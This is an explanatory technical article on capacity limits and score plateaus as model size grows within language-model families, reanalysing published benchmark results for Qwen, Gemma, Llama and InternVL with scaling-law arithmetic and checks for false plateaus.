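# Capacity bottlenecks and plateaus in language models as parameter count grows within a family

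## What parameters, model families and plateaus are

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and it writes by using these probabilities to choose one token after another. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and the model's size is its number of parameters. Developers often release models of several sizes together under one name and generation, with broadly similar design and data. Such a group is called a model family. For example, Meta's Llama 3 family includes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family starts at 0.6 billion.

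Larger models in a family usually do better, but some test scores rise with every increase in size while others hardly change over a wide range. A plateau is a range of sizes over which a measured ability improves little or not at all as parameters are added. One possible cause is a capacity limit, which is a limit on what a model can store, represent or compute because of its size or shape. But a flat score can also come from the test, the data or the training, and whether a larger model is worth its price depends on the cause.

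### Size, shape and training

Llama 3 and Qwen3 are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a second component transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The length of each vector is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth.

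A model's width and depth nearly determine its parameter count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates the count as 12 × layers × width², excluding the table that turns tokens into vectors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists three sizes with 32, 80 and 126 layers and widths of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, for which the approximation gives 6.4, 64 and 406 billion parameters. Each larger model in this family is both wider and deeper, so comparing their scores alone doesn't show which change mattered. Average prediction may not depend much on how the parameters are split between width and depth. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape at a fixed size, a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss (the average prediction error) of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. A single ability could still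 depend on depth or width far more than average prediction does.

All three Llama 3 models are dense, which means that every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model instead splits part of each layer into many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it has both a total size and an active size. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes Qwen3-30B-A3B as having 30.5 billion parameters in total and activating 3.3 billion per token, using 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. Neither number shows where the model belongs among the dense Qwen3 models. On SuperGPQA, an exam that covers many graduate disciplines, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives it 35.7 percent, between the dense 14-billion model (34.3) and the dense 32-billion one (39.8). On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 59.0, slightly below the dense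 8-billion model. A curve of scores against size is easier to read if it includes only dense models. Qwen3 suits that purpose because its six dense sizes form a fairly smooth series from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, as *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

Parameter count is also hard to separate from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A good estimate of compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, using active rather than total parameters for a mixture-of-experts model. For the largest Llama 3, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, matching Meta's reported figure. Every Qwen3 model was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so compute is roughly proportional to active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates 3.7 × 10²³ operations for the 1.7-billion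 model and 1.7 × 10²⁴ for the 8-billion one. By contrast, the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives 12 trillion training tokens for the smallest dense model and 7 trillion for the other dense models. A small gap in scores between the two smallest Qwen2 models might therefore mean that the larger model's extra parameters did little, or that the smaller model's extra data made up for having fewer parameters.

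Everything so far concerns pre-training, the first large run on text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, such as practice in following instructions or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Developers may treat the sizes differently in post-training too. For example, the smaller Qwen3 models went through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. Comparing base models therefore usually isolates the effect of size better.

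### The scaling law for loss

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 14 percent.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or a test score, to parameters, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, with ample data, each doubling of the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Their simplest formula predicts that the loss approaches zero as models grow. They knew that the loss would have to level off above zero, because text is never fully predictable.

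Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the part that comes from the unpredictability of text and that no model can remove. A/Nᵃ is the cost of having only N parameters: even a perfectly trained transformer of that size falls short of the ideal. B/Dᵇ is the cost of stopping after D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

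With these numbers the parameter term is about 0.17 at 8 billion parameters, 0.08 at 70 billion and 0.04 at 700 billion. The last two sizes are well beyond the models in the fit, so they are only illustrative. A tenfold increase in parameters divides the term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, from any starting size. The first step here, slightly under tenfold, lowers the term by about 0.09, and the second lowers it by less than 0.05. A curve can therefore flatten a good deal without reaching a hard limit, just because each increase has less of the term left to remove.

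The formula also distinguishes a shortage of parameters from a shortage of data. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes its parameter term 0.05 and its data term 0.25. By the formula, adding parameters could have lowered its loss by at most 0.05. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its terms are 0.08 and 0.16, which add up to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

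This work produced the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train it on far more tokens. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, was trained on roughly 60,000 tokens per parameter. If the formula held that far outside its data, this model's parameter term would be 0.42 and its data term 0.07, so it is at least plausible that the small models in modern families are limited more by parameters than by tokens.

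Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* by refitting the formula to 240 data points recovered from a published plot. They got a floor of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37, and traced most of the discrepancy with the original fit to rounding and to a fitting routine that had stopped too early. With their values of A = 482 and a = 0.348, the parameter term hardly changed and still rounds to 0.17, 0.08 and 0.04 at the same three sizes.

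The constants change with the training text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a parameter exponent of 0.47 on one dataset and, on Wikipedia text, values of A ranging from 239 to over 4 million depending on the design of the experiment. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, warn that the equation, the training setup and the optimisation method can each alter the result. *Skaling* (2026) presents a modified equation that extrapolates with less error in most cases. The general pattern of shrinking gains above a floor is safer to rely on than any particular value.

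### From loss to a test score

A steady fall in loss does not show how any one ability changes, partly because loss is an average over all text. If an ability matters for one token in ten thousand, and a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to zero, the average falls by only 0.0005, which is too little to notice on a plot. The average can also improve while the ability stays the same.

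In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks of increasing width on an artificial dataset of 500 separate puzzles, some common and some rare. On each puzzle, networks below a rough size failed and larger ones succeeded, and the common puzzles tended to be solved at smaller sizes. These jumps added up to a smooth power law in the loss over the whole set, so the average loss did not show them.

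The pattern is less clear in real text. In Pythia, a family of research models, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss dropped abruptly at one size on some tokens but improved at several sizes on most. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a related finding that, during training, splitting the loss by groups of examples reveals breakthroughs that the mean obscures. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence for or against sudden gains in particular skills.

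Test scores in turn depend on loss, and the relationship is often curved. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) cites earlier work that describes scores as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. On a test with four options per question, the curve starts at 25 percent, the result of guessing, and can't pass 100. The same small drop in loss may add nothing near the bottom of the curve, many points in the middle and almost nothing near the top. The curve also depends on the pre-training data. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size and even design, as long as that data stays fixed. This gives some support for using loss to compare models within a family that shares its data, but not for comparing models from different families.

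### Five shapes of score

As size grows, a score can show a steady gain, a diminishing gain, a plateau, a plateau followed by a rise, or a decline. "Steady" here means gaining about the same number of points each time size is multiplied by the same factor, because sizes in a family grow by factors and plots normally use a logarithmic axis. The base models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* and their predecessors, Qwen2.5, show all of these patterns except the decline.

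| Shape | Family and test | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Scores (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Qwen3, SuperGPQA | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 15, 21, 28, 32, 34, 40 |
| Diminishing gain | Qwen3, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 60, 75, 88, 90, 92, 93 |
| Plateau from 8 billion | Qwen3, MATH | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 32, 44, 54, 61, 62, 62 |
| Plateau, then a rise | Qwen2.5, GPQA (graduate science questions) | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 25, 24, 26, 36, 33, 48, 46 |

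The flat parts of these curves have different meanings. On GSM8K, the best dense model has only 7 points left to gain, so the test leaves little room to measure further improvement. On MATH, the dense models stop improving with 38 points still to gain. The largest model of the same generation, a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active, scores 72 on MATH. Its different design makes it hard to say how much of the extra 10 points comes from size.

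GPQA has four options per question, and the three smallest Qwen2.5 models score no better than guessing. They may well differ in their knowledge of science by amounts the test can't detect. With only those three sizes, the scores would look like a plateau, because the rise appears only in the larger models. In the next generation, the rise came at a smaller size. Qwen3 scored 37 percent with 4 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5 scored 26 percent with 3 billion. Changes in data and training seem to explain a gap that large better than the extra billion parameters do.

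The largest dense model in the Qwen3 report scores at least as high as the smallest on all 15 tests. Declines with size do occur elsewhere, and researchers call them inverse scaling. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) lists inverse scaling among the irregular patterns in a set of 46 tasks, only 18 of which improved smoothly and predictably. A dip between two neighbouring sizes, like the one from 36 to 33 on GPQA, is much weaker evidence of inverse scaling than a decline over the whole range.

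Someone with scores from several sizes of one family does best to start by measuring how many points the score gains when size grows by a given factor, and how far chance could have moved that number. The next step is to rule out false plateaus, which occur when scores sit at guessing level or near the test's maximum, or when the developer trained the sizes differently. If the plateau remains, it makes sense to look for a limit that could cause it, such as too little room for facts, layers that are too narrow, or too few layers for the steps a problem needs. Changing the training at fixed size then tests the suspected limit, because a score that rises without new parameters was not at a hard limit of size. Forecasting a larger model's score is best left until last, because extrapolating from a false plateau carries the error to the next size.

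## Measuring how much each capability gains from size

Sizes within a family are unevenly spaced, so the raw gain from one model to the next can mislead. In Qwen3, the step from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters multiplies the size by 2.8, while the step from 8 to 14 billion multiplies it by only 1.75. The slope per tenfold puts both steps on the same scale. It is the number of percentage points that a score gains for each tenfold increase in parameters:

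slope per tenfold = (S₂ − S₁) / log₁₀(N₂ / N₁)

The slope between two models is (S₂ − S₁) / log₁₀(N₂ / N₁), where S₁ and S₂ are the scores of the smaller and the larger model in percent, and N₁ and N₂ are their sizes. It gives the points gained per tenfold increase in size. A doubling is about 0.30 of a tenfold increase on this log scale, so a gain of 6 points from a doubling is a slope of about 20. The slope stays the same at every size if the gain is steady, and is close to zero at a plateau.

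The division also magnifies errors when the two sizes are close. If the two scores have independent errors e₁ and e₂, the error of the slope is √(e₁² + e₂²) / log₁₀(N₂ / N₁). Between 14 and 32 billion parameters, the divisor is 0.36, so a one-point error in the gain becomes an error of almost 3 points in the slope. Between 0.6 and 32 billion, the divisor is 1.73, and the same error becomes 0.6 points. Slopes between neighbouring sizes show where a curve bends, but they are much noisier than slopes over a wide range.

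### Qwen3 on newly generated problems

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on problems that a program generates for each test, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The 44 tasks form three suites. Easy covers arithmetic and simple statistics on lists of numbers, Medium covers number sequences, and Hard covers puzzles such as Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. Each open model answered 1,000 problems per task variation, and its overall score is the plain average of its scores on the three suites. The Qwen3 models tested are post-trained, not base models.

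The table below shows scores for the six dense Qwen3 models, with the standard deviation over three repeats of the test. Each slope is calculated between the model size in that row and the size in the row above.

| Size (billions of parameters) | Overall score (percent) | Slope per tenfold (points) | Slope per tenfold (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 28.2 ± 3.9 | – | – |
| 1.7 | 45.8 ± 3.2 | 39 | 1.69 |
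| 4 | 58.6 ± 2.7 | 35 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 59.8 ± 2.3 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 14 | 66.3 ± 1.8 | 27 | 1.15 |
| 32 | 68.1 ± 1.3 | 5 | 0.23 |

From 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, the gain is 17.5 points and the divisor is 0.452, so the slope is 39. From 14 to 32 billion, the gain is 1.8 points and the divisor is 0.359, so the slope is 5. Taking the standard deviations as errors gives 39 ± 11 for the smaller models and 5 ± 6 for the larger ones. The slope for the larger models could therefore be zero or about 10, but it is very unlikely to match the slope for the smaller ones.

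Little of this flattening comes from the percentage scale, which compresses differences near 0 and 100. The log-odds of a score p, written as a fraction, are ln(p / (1 − p)), and they stretch the scale at both ends. Going from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 90 to 95 percent adds 0.75. For Qwen3, the slope falls by a factor of about 8 in percentage points and 7 in log-odds. The two factors are close because the scores lie between 28 and 68 percent, where log-odds rise almost linearly with the percentage.

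The curve flattens unevenly, though: it is nearly flat between 4 and 8 billion parameters, then rises steeply to 14 billion. Noise may explain much of this, since the 8-billion model scores 3.1 points below the straight line between its neighbours and its score has a standard deviation of 2.3. Measuring over wider ranges reduces the effect of noise. The slope is 37 from 0.6 to 4 billion and 10 from 4 to 32 billion, or 1.56 and 0.45 in log-odds, so gains slow markedly but don't plateau. The gain from 14 to 32 billion may also be small partly because the 14-billion model went through distillation and the 32-billion one did not.

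The overall score also doesn't show how differently the three suites change. From 14 to 32 billion parameters, Easy falls from 86.8 to 84.4 percent, Medium rises from 69.5 to 76.4, and Hard rises only slightly, from 42.5 to 43.4. The slope for Medium alone is 19. The larger model is clearly better at number sequences, but someone who saw only the overall score might conclude that it adds almost nothing.

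The Hard suite shows how the choice of problems affects a slope. Srivastava and colleagues found that models solved 80 to 90 percent of 4×4 Sudokus but under 10 percent of 9×9 ones, and that most open models solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to five disks but failed completely with six or more. On puzzles like these, a larger model gains points only if the test includes problems between the smaller model's limit and its own. The same two models could have a steep slope on a test full of six-disk problems and a flat one on a test that skips from five disks to eight.

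### Other families on the same problems

Qwen2.5's gains slow much less than Qwen3's. Its seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, score 9.4, 19.6, 24.8, 36.1, 41.3, 48.1 and 53.4 percent overall. The slope is 23 points per tenfold increase in parameters up to 7 billion and 17 from there to 72 billion, and no single step falls below 15. In log-odds the slope drops by about half, from 1.48 to 0.70, because log-odds give more weight to gains at very low scores, such as the first few here. On both scales, Qwen2.5 is still improving at 72 billion.

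Srivastava and colleagues describe the gains in both families as logarithmic, with diminishing returns. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of size adds the same number of points, which is roughly true of Qwen2.5. Qwen3's scores flatten faster than that, so the description understates its slowdown.

Gemma's scores on the Hard suite rise faster as the models grow. Models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters score 0.9, 11.4, 21.7 and 36.7 percent, which gives slopes of 17, 22 and 43 points per tenfold increase in parameters. In log-odds, the first step is the steepest because it starts near zero, but the third is still steeper than the second. These four sizes show no sign of a limit. Gemma's overall score also still rises from 12 to 27 billion parameters, with a slope of 26.

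These results count against the paper's conclusion that most open models meet a hard ceiling of about 30 to 35 percent on algorithmic tasks. Gemma's largest model scores 36.7 on the Hard suite, and Qwen3 passes 35 percent at 8 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, reaches 59.4. Many models do score below 35 percent, but several score higher, so the ceiling describes the models tested rather than a limit on what open models can do.

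### Basic arithmetic

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) also report falling scores on easy problems as their main finding about size in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*. They gave 53 models 14 simple tasks, including adding, sorting, counting even numbers and finding a median. Most tasks used lists of 8 to 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. Each open model answered 1,000 problems per task in each of three repeats, for a total of 42,000 answers.

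Qwen3's score rises from 50.0 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 86.5 percent at 14 billion, with scores of 70.2, 81.9 and 82.1 percent at the sizes in between. It then falls to 84.1 percent at 32 billion, a slope of −7 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters. Llama 3.1's score rises from 48.8 percent at 8 billion to 75.4 percent at 70 billion, a slope of 28.

Qwen3's score falls by 2.4 points, and the two scores have published standard deviations of 2.9 and 2.8. Taken at face value, these deviations make the fall unremarkable, but they are hard to interpret. Each repeat averages over 14,000 answers, so chance in the individual answers should move the average by only about 0.3 points. The published spread therefore seems to include some other source of variation. The experiment would need repeating with a clearer error estimate to support the paper's description of the curve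 as non-monotonic. Part of the fall could also come from answer format. The 14-billion-parameter model followed the requested format in 99.3 percent of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter model in 93.1 percent. The scoring program can still extract many answers that are in the wrong format, so these percentages don't show how many points were lost this way.

BeyondBench can't serve as independent confirmation. The two papers have the same lead authors. For every Qwen3 size, they also report the same average answer length on these problems and accuracies within 0.4 points of each other, so they probably draw on the same runs.

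The papers disagree about the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It scores 74.9 percent in the arithmetic study and 80.5 percent on BeyondBench's Easy suite, and its average answer length also differs between them. The 32-billion model scores about 73 percent in both. The slope between the two sizes is therefore 6 in the arithmetic study, which is nearly a plateau, and 21 in BeyondBench, which is a substantial rise.

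The Qwen2.5 results are another reason not to rely on a single step. In the arithmetic study, the scores are 21.3, 43.0, 45.8, 61.4, 63.7, 72.9 and 74.9 percent, and the successive slopes are 46, 9, 42, 8, 26 and 6. The step from 7 to 14 billion parameters alone would look like a plateau, and the next step, to 32 billion, would look like strong growth. Over wider ranges, the slope is 35 up to 7 billion parameters and 13 above that.

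The contrast between Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 doesn't show that Llama makes better use of added parameters. Llama has more room to improve, since even its 70-billion-parameter model scores below the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Qwen3 also generates about 3,000 tokens per answer, mostly intermediate reasoning, while the two Llama models generate 250 to 370. And because the study includes only two sizes of Llama 3.1, the Llama slope of 28 could combine a steep rise up to, say, 30 billion parameters with a plateau beyond that size.

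### Knowledge and reasoning

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 post-trained models on 24 tests, which they sorted into two broad groups by what most of the questions demand. Knowledge tests mainly ask for facts, such as those about medicine or music. Reasoning tests mainly require calculation, inference or keeping track of a changing situation. For each model, they averaged results across 10 knowledge settings and 20 reasoning settings. Two families have three dense sizes each: Gemma 3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 3, 7 and 14 billion.

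In one comparison within model families, knowledge rose with size more consistently than reasoning did. The main example was Gemma 3, which showed a large gain in knowledge and a modest one in reasoning. Size varied together with data, design and post-training, so the comparison does not show that size caused the difference.

The published scores support the claim about knowledge, with a qualification. Gemma 3's average across ten knowledge settings under ordinary prompting is 56.3 percent at 4 billion parameters, 67.5 at 12 billion and 70.8 at 27 billion. The slope falls from 23 between the first two sizes to 9 between the last two, so knowledge gains also slow. In Qwen2.5, the same average rises from 57.6 percent at 3 billion to 78.9 at 14 billion, a slope of 32. More than half of that gain comes from HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of spotting false content that supplies three of the ten settings.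 The 3-billion model scores about 50 percent on it, the result of guessing, and the 14-billion model scores 85 to 94. On the other seven settings, the average rises from 61.3 to 74.5 percent, a slope of 20.

The modest gain in reasoning is harder to see in the individual scores. Eight of the 20 reasoning settings are mathematics tests, and Gemma 3 gains at least 11 points on every one of them between 4 and 27 billion parameters. Three of them can stand beside the knowledge average:

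| Gemma 3, ordinary prompting | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion | Slope per tenfold, 4 to 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten knowledge settings | 56.3 | 67.5 | 70.8 | 17 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 81.4 | 89.2 | 92.7 | 14 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 73.2 | 84.2 | 87.8 | 18 |
| AMC (school competition papers) | 37.3 | 53.0 | 60.4 | 28 |

Mathematics scores therefore rise about as fast as knowledge scores in this family. The smaller gain in the reasoning average must come either from the other twelve settings, which include reading comprehension and everyday common sense, or from the scaling. The authors plotted each average on a scale from the lowest to the highest value among all models and prompting conditions, so a gain of the same number of points looks smaller on the axis with the wider spread.

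Prompting can also matter more than size. On MathQA, a multiple-choice math test, the smallest Gemma 3 model scores 25.8 percent with ordinary prompting and 73.6 percent when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. The largest scores 46.7 and 85.3 percent. The slope is therefore 25 with ordinary prompting and 14 with step-by-step prompting. If a single prompt draws out reasoning poorly, reasoning scores will look erratic across sizes even when the underlying ability grows steadily. The study gives enough evidence to expect factual scores to rise with size, but only weak evidence that reasoning as a whole gains less.

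### Spatial reasoning from video

The most striking plateau comes from models that accept video as well as text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OVO-S-Bench*, wrote 1,680 multiple-choice questions about 348 videos, many of them filmed by someone walking or driving. A model sees the video only up to the moment of the question. The questions have four levels:

- perceiving the current view, such as judging a distance
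- recalling places and objects that have left the view
- working something out, such as planning a route or imagining a turn
- forming a map that does not depend on the viewer's position, for example to tell which direction one room lies from another

The size comparison covers models from three families, each given 128 evenly spaced frames per video and run with written reasoning switched off. Scores on the first two levels, perception and recall, rise roughly in a straight line when model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis. From the smallest to the largest model, Qwen3-VL gains 11.8 points on perception and 9.5 on recall, Qwen3.5 gains 13.9 and 14.5, and InternVL-3.5 gains 20.3 and 16.2. Scores on the third level are uneven, with Qwen3-VL scoring 54.5 percent at 4 billion parameters, 49.9 at 30 billion and 61.2 at 235 billion.

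On the map level, InternVL-3.5 scores 39.7 percent with 4 billion parameters and 40.5 percent with 241 billion, a gain of 0.8 points from a 60-fold increase in size. People who watched the videos without knowing the question in advance scored 79.2 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck "is not a capacity problem" and that scaling alone will not remove it.

The 60-fold increase in total parameters overstates the change in computation, because the largest InternVL-3.5 model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 28 billion parameters per token, only 7 times as many as the 4-billion model. Every slope in the study therefore depends on whether total or active parameters are counted. For perception and recall, the slopes are 5 to 9 points per tenfold increase in total parameters and 9 to 14 points per tenfold increase in active parameters. The difference is small on the map level,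 where the InternVL slope is at most 1 point with either count.

The number of questions matters more. The published percentages are consistent with about 270 questions at this level, in three groups that count equally. If so, and if two models' errors were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of roughly 4 points from chance alone. A true gain of 5 points could easily appear as 0.8, but a gain as large as InternVL's 20 points on perception would have been visible.

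Among the other families, Qwen3-VL's dense models also stall, scoring 41.4 percent at 4 billion parameters and 41.2 at 32 billion. Qwen3.5 improves from 38.7 percent at 4 billion to 47.7 at 27 billion, a slope of 11. However, its 9-billion model scores only 36.6, and its largest model, with 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters, scores 45.4.

The level's average combines three groups of questions with very different curves. The Qwen3-VL sizes below are total parameter counts, and the largest model has 22 billion active parameters.

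| Qwen3-VL, map level (percent) | 4 billion | 32 billion | 235 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions between places | 25.7 | 32.7 | 45.5 |
| Which places connect or adjoin | 70.0 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| Matching the path to a map | 28.3 | 22.6 | 20.8 |

As model size increases, accuracy at judging directions improves by 20 points. Accuracy on questions about connections stays near 70 percent, and accuracy on path matching stays near or below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Because these two barely improve, the average understates how much larger models gain at judging directions.

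Written reasoning tests the capacity claim more directly because it changes what a model can do without adding parameters. Turning reasoning on raises the map score by 10 points in both the 9-billion and 27-billion Qwen3.5 models. Their ordinary scores were therefore not the most that models of those sizes could achieve, which partly supports the authors. But written reasoning lets a model spread its work over many tokens, while answering without it requires the model to finish in far fewer passes through its layers. A limit on depth, which is a capacity limit, would therefore produce the same pattern. The gain is also not general, since reasoning lowers the map score by 4.3 points in the 4-billion Qwen3-VL model and by 1.2 in the 32-billion one.

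The paper's conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. Enlarging these models under their current training has done little for some kinds of map question. A general shortage of parameters is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models may still lack depth or suitable training data, or the questions may be too hard to show partial progress.

### A plateau inside the model

A plateau can also appear in a measure of a model's internal activity. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured the share of layers in which adding a system prompt clearly changes the pattern of the model's internal vectors. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places before the user's text. In Qwen2.5, the share rises from 3.6 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 18.8 percent at 14 billion, then levels off at 19.4 percent at 32 billion and 20.1 percent at 72 billion.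 In Llama, it rises from 35.7 percent at 3 billion to 59.4 percent at 8 billion and 64.2 percent at 70 billion.

Usama and Chang read this as a difference between the two designs. The late rise in Llama is uncertain because the error ranges at 8 and 70 billion parameters overlap, and the 8-billion model is Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, a relative of Llama with its own training. The flattening in Qwen2.5 is clearer. Between 14 and 72 billion parameters, the family gains about 1 point on the internal measure but 12 points on BeyondBench, so a flat internal measure is a poor guide to whether abilities have stopped growing.

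### What rises, slows and stalls

The table groups the main results by slope, measured in points per tenfold increase in parameters. Sizes in brackets are in billions of parameters, and an asterisk marks a slope calculated from only two sizes. For the vision-language families, slopes and sizes use total parameters.

| Pattern | Family and measure | Slope over smaller sizes | Slope over larger sizes |
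|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Qwen2.5, BeyondBench overall | 23 (0.5 to 7) | 17 (7 to 72) |
| Rises | Gemma, BeyondBench Hard suite | 19 (1 to 12) | 43* (12 to 27) |
| Rises | Llama 3.1, basic arithmetic | – | 28* (8 to 70) |
| Rises | Three vision-language families, perception and recall | 5 to 9 over the whole range | 5 to 9 over the whole range |
| Slows | Qwen3, BeyondBench overall | 37 (0.6 to 4) | 10 (4 to 32) |
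| Slows | Qwen2.5, basic arithmetic | 35 (0.5 to 7) | 13 (7 to 72) |
| Slows | Gemma 3, knowledge average | 23* (4 to 12) | 9* (12 to 27) |
| Stalls | Qwen3, basic arithmetic | 27 (0.6 to 14) | −7* (14 to 32) |
| Stalls | Qwen3, BeyondBench Hard suite | 20 (0.6 to 14) | 3* (14 to 32) |
| Stalls | InternVL-3.5, map questions | – | 0.5* (4 to 241) |
| Stalls | Qwen2.5, share of layers that a system prompt changes | 16 (1.5 to 14) | 2 (14 to 72) |

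## Checking whether a flat curve is real

A false plateau can usually be detected from the scores, the answers or the training details, and checking these tends to cost far less than training or running a larger model.

### Scores at guessing level

A floor effect is a flat curve caused by every model scoring near chance, as the three smallest Qwen2.5 models do on GPQA. Even a model that has learned a little about the subject scores about 25 percent on four-option questions if what it has learned is too weak to change which option it picks.

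Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, reports a very flat curve of this kind. The experiments date from January 2024 and cover two older families, OPT (seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters) and Pythia (five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion). Each model answered 250 four-option questions from the mathematics subjects of MMLU. Accuracy stayed at 19 to 20 percent at every size, while the loss fell by 31 percent, from 3.1 to 2.1. On simple arithmetic, accuracy rose from 2.4 to 31 percent over the same range of sizes. Marín concludes that scaling these families beyond 1 to 2 billion parameters adds little on knowledge-intensive tasks, but leaves open whether other designs share the limit.

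Sampling error is the first thing to check. For a model with true accuracy p on n questions, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.2 and n = 250, that is 2.5 points. A single score of 20 percent is about two standard errors below chance, which is somewhat unlikely for a model that guesses. With seven models guessing independently, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 7 points. The OPT scores lie between 19.2 and 20.4 percent, a spread of three questions out of 250. Independent guessing almost never produces scores that close together.

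A shared habit of picking the same option would produce a flat curve below chance. If every model nearly always picks option A, and A is correct in 50 of the 250 questions, every model scores about 20 percent whatever its size, because the score depends on how often A is correct. Marín also suspects a systematic bias, but towards wrong answers in general. Shuffling the options can distinguish these explanations, since a model that always picks A would move to about 25 percent, while one that prefers wrong answers for their content would stay below that.

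The falling loss is compatible with either. If it measures the probability of the correct letter, a loss of 3.1 means a typical probability of 4.5 percent, and a loss of 2.1 means 12 percent. A model that spread its probability evenly over the four answer letters would reach 25 percent, a loss of 1.39. Even the largest models do worse than that, so all of the improvement could come from learning that a letter belongs in that position, rather than from learning any mathematics. A better measure is the correct letter's share of the total probability given to the four letters, because it rises above 25 percent only if the model favours the right option.

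Another result in the same paper casts doubt on the 20 percent figure. In a separate experiment, two of the OPT models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, start from MMLU scores of 50 and 44 percent. All the MMLU scores in that experiment are multiples of 1/16, so the test may have had as few as 16 questions, which would give a standard error of 12 points. Even so, a model with a true accuracy of 20 percent would rarely score that high. The two experiments probably used different questions or scored the answers differently. Format alone can change scores considerably. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on an open model family, measures how much several models' MMLU scores vary across 12 formats. The standard deviation was about 1 point for the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models but 6.9 points for Mistral 7B, a model from another developer.

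Later model families show that the ceiling is not general. The table gives base-model scores on the full MMLU from *Gemma 2* and the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which includes its own tests of Gemma 3.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | MMLU (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 53, 63, 73, 77, 81, 84 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 52, 71, 75 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 26, 60, 74, 79 |

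These are also transformers that predict the next token, and all three families gain many points beyond 2 billion parameters. The whole test covers much more than mathematics, so it doesn't repeat Marín's measurement exactly, but Qwen3's scores on the MATH competition problems also rise, from 32 to 62 percent. Gemma 3's smallest model scores at guessing level and the next one scores far higher, so a family that stopped at 1 billion parameters would have looked as stuck as OPT. Marín's result may still fairly describe what OPT and Pythia can do on these questions in this format, but it is poor evidence for a capacity limit.

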